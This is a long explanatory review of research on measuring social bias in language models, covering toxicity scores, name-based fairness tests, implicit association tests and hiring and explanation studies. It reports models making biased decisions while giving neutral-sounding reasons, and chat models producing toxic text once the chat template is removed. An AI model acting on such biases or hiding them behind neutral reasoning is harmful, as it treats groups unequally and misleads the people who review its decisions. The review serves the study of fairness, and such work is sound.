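Sentiment scores are further from the minimum, so they can still show differences between groups. Word choice can too, but it needs careful interpretation. *HALF* found that GPT-4.1 used much more male language about "American actors" and more female language about "American actresses". Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a text about an actress will usually call her "she".

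By 2024, developers were paying less attention to these comparisons. Leidinger and Rogers note that the papers introducing GPT-3 and other early models reported bias scores, but technical reports on newer models seldom discussed bias testing. They argue that companies had shifted their attention to explicit harms and legal liability. Low toxicity scores could encourage that shift, but they don't measure whether a model writes equally well about and for every group.

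### OpenAI's comparison of users' names

Comparing answers directly can reveal differences even when none of the text is hostile. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues did this at OpenAI with 1.1 million prompts from ChatGPT users. First-person fairness concerns how a chatbot treats the user, not the people it writes about.

ChatGPT can remember a user's name. The researchers took the first messages of real conversations, generated new answers to each with different names in memory, and compared the answers. They tested six OpenAI models, using names associated with women and men and with Asian, Black, Hispanic and White Americans. They sorted the prompts into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or a cover letter.

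GPT-4o compared pairs of answers to the same message. For each pair, it judged whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. The researchers didn't tell it which name had led to which answer. In an earlier version they did, and GPT-4o labelled almost every difference harmful, often even when they swapped the names.

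Answers vary by chance, so some pairs will fit a stereotype even if the name has no effect. One user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT chose each meaning half the time for everyone, 25% of pairs would give the education projects to Ashley and the engineering projects to Anthony. Another 25% would do the opposite. The researchers therefore subtract one rate from the other:

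net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that fit its reverse

Here the result is zero. If Ashley got education projects 60% of the time and Anthony 40%, the shares would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, for a net rate of 20 percentage points, which is the difference between 60% and 40%. The names affected ChatGPT's answers to this message, but the effect disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some".

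The net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model on a random sample of English prompts. It was highest for open-ended tasks, especially story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task. Reverse stereotypes were about a tenth as common as stereotypes in the expected direction, so the low net rates didn't come from large opposite effects cancelling out.

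Rates were about twice as high when the name was in ChatGPT's memory as when it was in the custom instructions that users write.

Training also reduced stereotype rates. On 19 sets of prompts chosen partly because they showed bias, the finished models' rates were roughly 8% to 37% of their rates before reinforcement learning, in which developers reward preferred answers. The judge's assessments showed no significant differences between groups in the accuracy, clarity or overall quality of the answers.

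The results for gender are more reliable than those for race. Eloundou and colleagues had people rate about 50 pairs of answers for each comparison, and correlated their average ratings with GPT-4o's:

| Comparison | Correlation between GPT-4o and people |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 |
| Asian and White names | 0.75 |
| Black and White names | 0.67 |
| Hispanic and White names | 0.34 |

GPT-4o generally found fewer harmful stereotypes for race than for gender, but with correlations this low it may have missed some. For Hispanic names, the largest Llama 3.1 model agreed with people substantially better than GPT-4o did, with a correlation of 0.69, although Eloundou and colleagues say that judges from other companies did not. These correlations are imprecise because there were so few pairs, but a second judge would be a useful check on the racial comparisons.

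The researchers also looked for harmless differences. GPT-4o rated the answer given to the user with a woman's name as simpler in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Its simplicity ratings correlated at only 0.48 with people's, so users might not notice the difference. In stories, the main character was female slightly more often when the user had a woman's name.

The method detects only differences caused by names. If women or men get worse answers because they write in different styles or about different subjects, the test will not show it. Eloundou and colleagues also point out that a chatbot that never responded would have no name bias, so a low stereotype rate is a good result only if the answers are useful.

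### Whether low scores mean weak associations

A chat model can avoid writing hostile text and still associate groups with good or bad things. Leidinger and Rogers found evidence of this when they removed the chat template, the formatting that marks where a user's message begins and ends. Without it, the models acted more like base models and refused far less.

| Model | Toxic answers with template | Toxic answers without template |
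|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 136 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 148 |
| Starling 7B | 0 | 155 |
| Falcon 7B | 162 | 90 |

Having more answers to score explains some of the increase, but not most of it. If Llama 2 had answered every prompt, its 136 toxic answers would still be 6.5% of the total, compared with 0.2% of its answers in the chat format. Falcon was the exception, and its developers had not trained it with a template. The other models could evidently still produce toxic text about these groups, but their chat training had mostly stopped them from doing so in a conversation.

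Before testing associations more directly in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4 on three existing bias tests in December 2023 and found little bias. When a question didn't give enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose at least 93.7% of the time. In 70 hypothetical decisions, it answered yes 89.2% of the time for White people and 90.8% for Black people. On BOLD, its average anger score was between 0.005 and 0.007 for every gender, race and religion, which is another floor effect. Sentiment varied more, from 0.092 for atheism to 0.34 for women.

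Bai and colleagues then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to study attitudes that people may not admit to. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) explains that the human version measures how quickly people respond to paired concepts. A model has no comparable response time, so Bai and colleagues had it pair words with groups. A score of 1 means the model always followed the stereotype, 0 means no preference, and −1 means it always did the reverse.

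GPT-4 had strong associations in many of the 21 categories, but some of them were not stable. These are its scores in a pilot study and a larger replication:

| Category | Pilot | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disability | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Age | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Career | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Islam | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Hispanic | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Arab/Muslim | 0.56 | −1.00 |

The results for skin tone and disability are convincing because they stayed close to 1 when Bai and colleagues reworded the prompts. Rewording changed the Arab/Muslim result from a clear stereotype to its complete reverse, and with two other wordings it was not significantly different from zero. A single run of this test is therefore weak evidence about any one group.

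A toxicity scorer would miss nearly all of these associations. When Bai and colleagues ran GPT-4's word pairings through a moderation tool, the tool flagged none of them in 18 of the 21 categories. Pairing a group with a negative word needn't produce a rude or hateful sentence, so a model can score almost zero for toxicity and almost 1 for association.

A score of 1 doesn't mean the association is strong, because a model with only a slight preference for one pairing may produce it every time. The chat models may have done this when they had to name a stereotyped group in Saeed's debates. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024, preprint) also says that the test is not meant to suggest that models work like human minds. "Implicit" here describes the kind of test, not an unconscious attitude.

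Refusals affect this test too. In the replication, the smallest Llama 2 chat model gave no usable response in six of the 21 categories, and its average score was 0.028. The largest Llama 2 model refused in one category and averaged 0.251. The smaller model may have weaker associations, or it may have been less willing or able to do the task.

Newer models often reason step by step before answering, which can lower their scores. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that turning on reasoning reduced measured bias on a similar test by up to 91%, although the effect depended on the model and the type of bias. The model may be recognizing a stereotype and choosing a more balanced answer. If so, the association could still affect its output when it answers without reasoning. Running the test with and without reasoning would show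 how much reasoning lowers the score.

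## Whether gaps in test prompts predict harm in use

The fifth premise behind a claim of bias is that the gap bears on harm in real use. Hardly anyone reads the completions from a bias test, so a gap matters to people outside the laboratory only if it also appears in text they read or in decisions about them. A test that predicts such outcomes has predictive validity.

### What would count as evidence

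The easiest evidence to collect is whether a test agrees with other measures. If several tests of gender bias rank the same models in the same order, they probably measure something in common. Their agreement is weak evidence about harm, because tests that use the same scorer or similar prompts can share the same mistakes.

The evidence is stronger if gaps on test prompts predict differences in an application. To check this, a researcher measures each model's gap on the test prompts, then measures how differently it treats groups in a task people use it for, such as summarizing résumés. If the test is useful, models with larger gaps should also show larger differences in the task. This check requires many models, or many versions of one model, because a correlation across three or four is very weak evidence.

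Researchers should also be able to explain how the text could harm someone. For example, a model might leave out more of women's experience than men's when it summarizes résumés, and a recruiter who reads only the summaries might then interview fewer women. Researchers can check each of these steps separately. The steps also show which gap to measure. Here, researchers should compare the share of relevant experience left out for women and men, rather than the sentiment of the summaries.

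### Short tests and realistic writing tasks

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked whether short tests of gender and occupation predict bias in longer, more realistic writing. They used three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM, all trained to follow instructions.

The short tests were much like those in the GPT-3 paper. One asked whom "he" or "she" refers to in a sentence about two workers. The others compared the probabilities of male and female words after a phrase such as "accountant is". In the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and paragraphs for people learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per occupation for each task, and the researchers used pronouns to classify each text as about a man or a woman.

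They calculated three scores over 40 occupations, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female workers. Neutrality is the average distance from an equal split, skew is the average lean towards men, and the stereotype score shows how closely the model follows each occupation's majority. These invented models show how the scores differ:

| What the model writes | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
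|---|---|---|---|
| Every worker is a man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Every worker has the majority gender for the job | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half the workers in every job are men | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the three Llama models, the middle-sized one looked least biased on all three short tests. In the realistic tasks, it had the best neutrality score only in the English exercises, the best skew score only in the bedtime stories, and the best stereotype score in none. The model that looked best on the short tests was therefore best in two of nine comparisons, whereas a model picked at random would be best in three on average. Lum and colleagues describe a similar pattern for the Flan-PaLM models.

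Nine related comparisons of three models can't rule out a modest relationship, and looking only at which model came first ignores how close the others were. But results also differed among the realistic tasks, so no short test could have predicted all of them. A bias score from bedtime stories may predict bias in English exercises no better than a score from the prompt "accountant is".

The study didn't directly test whether gaps in sentiment, regard or toxicity predict harm in use, since it measured only the gender of the people in the text. The researchers suggest that stereotyped stories could narrow children's ideas of which jobs are open to them, but they didn't test this or any other effect on readers.

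### Bias inside a model and bias in its applications

Older studies examined whether bias inside a model predicts bias in systems built from it. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so "he" may be closer to "career" than "she" is. A standard test called WEAT measures such differences.

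The researchers made embeddings more or less biased, either by changing the training text or by adjusting the embeddings after training. They then used them in English and Spanish systems that identified whom a pronoun referred to or detected hate speech. If WEAT were a good predictor, lower scores would have come with smaller differences in accuracy between groups. The two were moderately related for pronouns with one type of embedding, but no relationship held across tasks, languages and types of embedding.

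Later studies suggest that the correlation depends on how closely the two tests match. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using words taken from the application tests. The correlations for pronouns became moderate to high, but those for hate speech stayed close to zero. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation disappeared when the internal measure used a different dataset from the application. The internal measure then explained only 2.5% of the variation. If a test predicts bias only in applications that closely resemble it, a general-purpose test has limited predictive value.

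None of the systems that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested generated text. In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022), Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues did include generated text, but as the outcome to be predicted. They compared bias inside 19 models with results on two toxicity detection tasks and with the sentiment, toxicity and regard of BOLD completions.

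Correlations between internal bias and the sentiment and toxicity of completions ranged from −0.58 to 0.67. Only about 12 of the models could generate completions, so a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.58 to be statistically significant. Gaps in regard had weak negative correlations with the internal measure of stereotypes, at −0.21 for gender and −0.08 for race.

Matching the measures helped in some cases. When the researchers replaced the general pleasant and unpleasant words in one internal test with words typical of toxic and harmless comments, the test's correlation with gender gaps in toxicity rose from 0.21 to 0.91, but its correlation with racial gaps stayed at 0.41. These results suggest that tests of a model's internals can't replace tests of its completions, but they don't show whether gaps in completions predict harm to anyone.

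### A training method that reduced only some measures

If different tests measure the same bias, a change to the model that reduces one gap should reduce the others too. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) looked for this in a model trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the model and adds random noise during training. This is meant to stop the model from memorizing private text, but it could also weaken stereotypes the model would otherwise pick up.

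The researchers compared VaultGemma, a Google base model trained with this method, with two ordinary Google base models. They first tested whether each model gave a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a similar sentence without the stereotype. They then scored the models' completions of Wikipedia openings from BOLD and templates from HolisticBias. Each gap in the table is the average percentage-point difference between men and women in the shares of positive, neutral and negative completions.

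| Measure | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped sentence preferred (50% is neutral) | 58.0% | 63.0% | 64.3% |
| Regard gap, BOLD | 0.75 | 5.36 | 3.98 |
| Sentiment gap, BOLD | 2.60 | 6.46 | 2.25 |
| Regard gap, HolisticBias | 2.35 | 0.90 | 1.96 |
| Sentiment gap, HolisticBias | 2.15 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

VaultGemma had the weakest preference for stereotypes on four of the five sentence tests. On the fifth, where grammar alone gives the answer, the three models scored almost the same. But the gaps between groups in VaultGemma's completions were not consistently smaller. It had the smallest gap in four of 12 comparisons of regard, sentiment and toxicity across gender and race, the number expected by chance with three models. Three of those four were for regard and one was for toxicity.

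This is evidence that sentence probabilities and completions measure different things. It is weaker evidence about differential privacy, because VaultGemma also differs from Gemma 3 in design and from Gemma 2 in size. Many of the gaps are only one or two percentage points and have no confidence intervals, so chance could explain some of the disagreement.

The study also included tasks closer to decisions, such as predicting from a table of facts whether a defendant would reoffend. The models did little better than guessing on most of them. On the reoffending task, they gave everyone the same prediction, so the gap between Black and White defendants was necessarily zero. A test of decisions is therefore weak evidence about bias unless the model can do the task.

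### Explanations for rejected applicants

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured gaps in a possible application of language models. Banks, schools and employers can use a prediction model to make a decision and a language model to explain it to the person affected. In the European Union, people have a legal right to an explanation of some such decisions, and a poor explanation could make a decision harder to challenge.

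The researchers used four public datasets about credit, employment, school and law school. For each one, they trained a prediction model without attributes such as sex, race or age, and selected 100 people with an unfavourable prediction. They linked these predictions to outcomes such as a refused loan, a refused promotion or compulsory remedial classes. They used SHAP, a standard method, to calculate how much each fact about a person had affected the prediction. Five language models then wrote an explanation based on the person's profile and the three most influential facts.

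Each language model wrote explanations with the person's true attributes shown, with them hidden, and with one attribute swapped. If girls and boys get different explanations only when their sex is shown, the label is the likely cause. If the difference remains when their sex is hidden, something else in their profiles must be causing it.

The researchers measured sentiment with the opinion-word ratio, rescaled to run from −1 (only negative words) to 1 (only positive words). Six differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons:

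| Model | Explanations compared | Average sentiment | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Girls and boys at school | 0.44 and 0.37 | 0.011 |
| GPT-4.1 | The same girls, labelled as girls and as boys | 0.44 and 0.36 | 0.002 |
| GPT-4o mini | Older credit applicants, with their true age and with the age 25 | 0.04 and −0.03 | 0.048 |
| GPT-4o mini | Students before and after a change of label to bad health | 0.44 and 0.38 | 0.005 |
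| Mistral Large | Younger students, with age hidden and shown | 0.42 and 0.29 | 0.025 |
| Ministral 14B | Male and female credit applicants, all labelled as male | 0.12 and 0.03 | 0.004 |

The result for girls and boys is the most convincing because several comparisons support it. Relabelling girls as boys lowered the sentiment of their explanations to about the level for actual boys. Sentiment did not differ significantly between girls and boys when their sex was hidden or when all were labelled as boys. The label therefore seems to have caused the gap. Chance could explain some of the other results, since the study made hundreds of sentiment comparisons and corrected for them in small batches.

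The effect is also small. A sentiment of 0.44 means that 72% of the opinion words are positive, and 0.36 means that 68% are. In an explanation with 25 opinion words, that is a change from 18 positive words to 17. The researchers didn't ask students or applicants to read the explanations, so nobody knows whether these readers would notice the difference or be less likely to challenge a decision because of it.

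### What an application adds to the measurement

Unlike most test completions, an explanation can be checked against the facts. Some of the largest gaps Van den Bulck and colleagues found were in accuracy. In the employment data, one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases. Because 53% of the women and 26% of the men had that much experience, the error affected women more. The model correctly described whether the most important fact had helped or hurt the employee in only 37% of women's cases, compared with 70% of men's.

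An employee who read such an explanation could work to fix something that had helped her. A sentiment score could easily miss this, since a false explanation can be as polite as a true one. The model could also cause this harm without treating the group labels differently. It made the same mistake about anyone with that amount of experience, and changing young employees' stated age hardly affected the accuracy of its explanations.

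The 250-word limit created another problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes added a sentence to reassure law school applicants that their race and gender had played no part in the decision. It did so for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones, and relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their rate to 10%. The disclaimer left less room for other facts, so some applicants got slightly less information. Explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 28.0% of the less important facts when race was hidden but only 14.7% when it was shown. Each applicant had just three such facts, so the average number mentioned fell from about 0.8 to 0.4.

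Hiding the attributes removed most of the differences caused by labels, but not the factual errors, so knowing the cause helps in choosing a remedy. The two most accurate models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant differences between groups when the attributes were hidden. The study didn't give the same models a standard completion test, so it can't show whether such a test would have predicted any of these problems.

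### When decisions go the other way

Decisions about jobs and loans can also favour the groups that models portray more negatively. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, gave Anthropic's Claude 2.0 a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to offer an accountant a job or approve a loan. They varied the person's age, race and gender to make 9,450 prompts. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person.

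They measured discrimination as the difference between groups in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". With a score of 1, a 50% chance of approval would rise to 73%, but a 95% chance would rise only to 98%. When the model approves nearly everyone, a preference changes the probabilities only slightly, so it is easier to detect in log odds. The floor effect in toxicity scores is a similar problem.

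Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-White people over White men, and it was less favourable to older people. Race effects were smaller when the prompt gave a name instead of a racial label, and the effect for Black names was not statistically significant. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal removed most of the differences. Tamkin and colleagues caution that real decisions may involve longer documents or a conversation, and that a person may make the final choice.

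Newer models often show gaps in the same direction in hiring. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, approved only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most also favoured women over men. One older model is too little evidence for a trend across generations, but the newer models come from eight companies.

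The early text tests usually found the opposite. GPT-3 tended to produce the least positive words about Black people, and GPT-2's completions about them had more negative regard than those about White people. The hiring studies tested different models, so the contrast doesn't prove that a single model's text and decisions would favour different groups. Even so, a gap in portrayal isn't enough to infer which group a newer model would favour in hiring.

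Even a test of decisions may not predict decisions in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with simple hiring tests in which models showed little bias after a warning against discrimination. When they added details such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in interview rates, always in favour of Black candidates and women. The models' written reasons sounded neutral, so reading them wouldn't have revealed the bias.

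Other hiring results suggest that the form of the decision matters. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), models that had to choose between equally qualified candidates picked women and Black candidates more often, although some models, including GPT-5, were more balanced. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, found that applicant-ranking systems could react as strongly to changes unrelated to demographics as to changes in race or gender. A gap in ranking may therefore come partly from general instability, so researchers need to compare it with the effect of an irrelevant change.

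### Strong associations with and without unequal decisions

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured associations and decisions in the same eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The study used Chilean surnames, some of which suggest high social status. Each model was given a surname and divided 100 points between possible backgrounds for that person, such as more and less prestigious universities. Each model also scored applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid, using profiles that were identical except for the name.

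Elite surnames received more high-status points than common ones in every model, by 6 to 62 points, though the 6-point difference was not statistically significant. The effect on decisions was close to zero. For five models, including Gemini, which had the strongest association, the study ruled out an effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation.

Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20, but with so few models the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. A correlation would also be hard to detect because nearly all the decision effects are close to zero. The stronger evidence is that a model can have a very large association that doesn't affect how it scores applicants.

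*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* provides the main evidence on the other side. The researchers tested models' word associations, then had the models make related decisions about two people at once. For example, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommended one for a secretary job and the other for an executive job. It recommended the White candidate for the executive job more often. Models made stereotyped decisions in 19 of 21 categories, and the word association test predicted these decisions better than a test based on embeddings did.

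The surname study gave models detailed evidence about each applicant and had them score applicants one at a time. The earlier study had models choose between two people whose profiles gave little reason to prefer either, and the researchers had designed the decisions to match the associations. A stereotype may influence a model mainly when the model must choose between people and has little other evidence. To test this, researchers could give the same models both tasks with the same names and vary how much evidence each profile contains.

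In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) proposed that a model can write even-handedly about groups and still act unequally towards them. Across 7,909 decisions by four models, they didn't find the pattern they had predicted, but they did find small differences in hiring scores, with White men's names scoring lowest. The models stated decisions but didn't carry them out, so the idea still needs to be tested on systems that act.

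### The case for completion tests

Completion tests are cheap and don't require a particular application. Testing a real hiring system takes cooperation from an employer, access to private data and care not to harm applicants. A researcher can run a completion test on a model the day it comes out, before anyone knows what companies will use it for. Completion tests have less of an advantage over tests that simulate decisions, since Morla and colleagues say their benchmark costs less than $10 per model.

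Completions also reveal associations that researchers didn't think to test for. A yes-or-no hiring test can show that a model rejects more people from one group, but its answers can't include a story in which two Muslims enter a synagogue with a bomb. Researchers who see such a story can check for the same association elsewhere, for instance in summaries of crime reports. If they don't find it there, it may still matter in another application.

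The strongest defence of completion tests is that a portrayal can do harm without leading to any decision. If a child hears a bedtime story in which every engineer is a man, or a Muslim reader asks for a story and gets one about terrorism, the text has already reached someone it could harm. A completion test can be useful here without predicting hiring, but its prompts need to resemble what parents and readers ask for, and someone still has to find out how the text affects the people who read or hear it.
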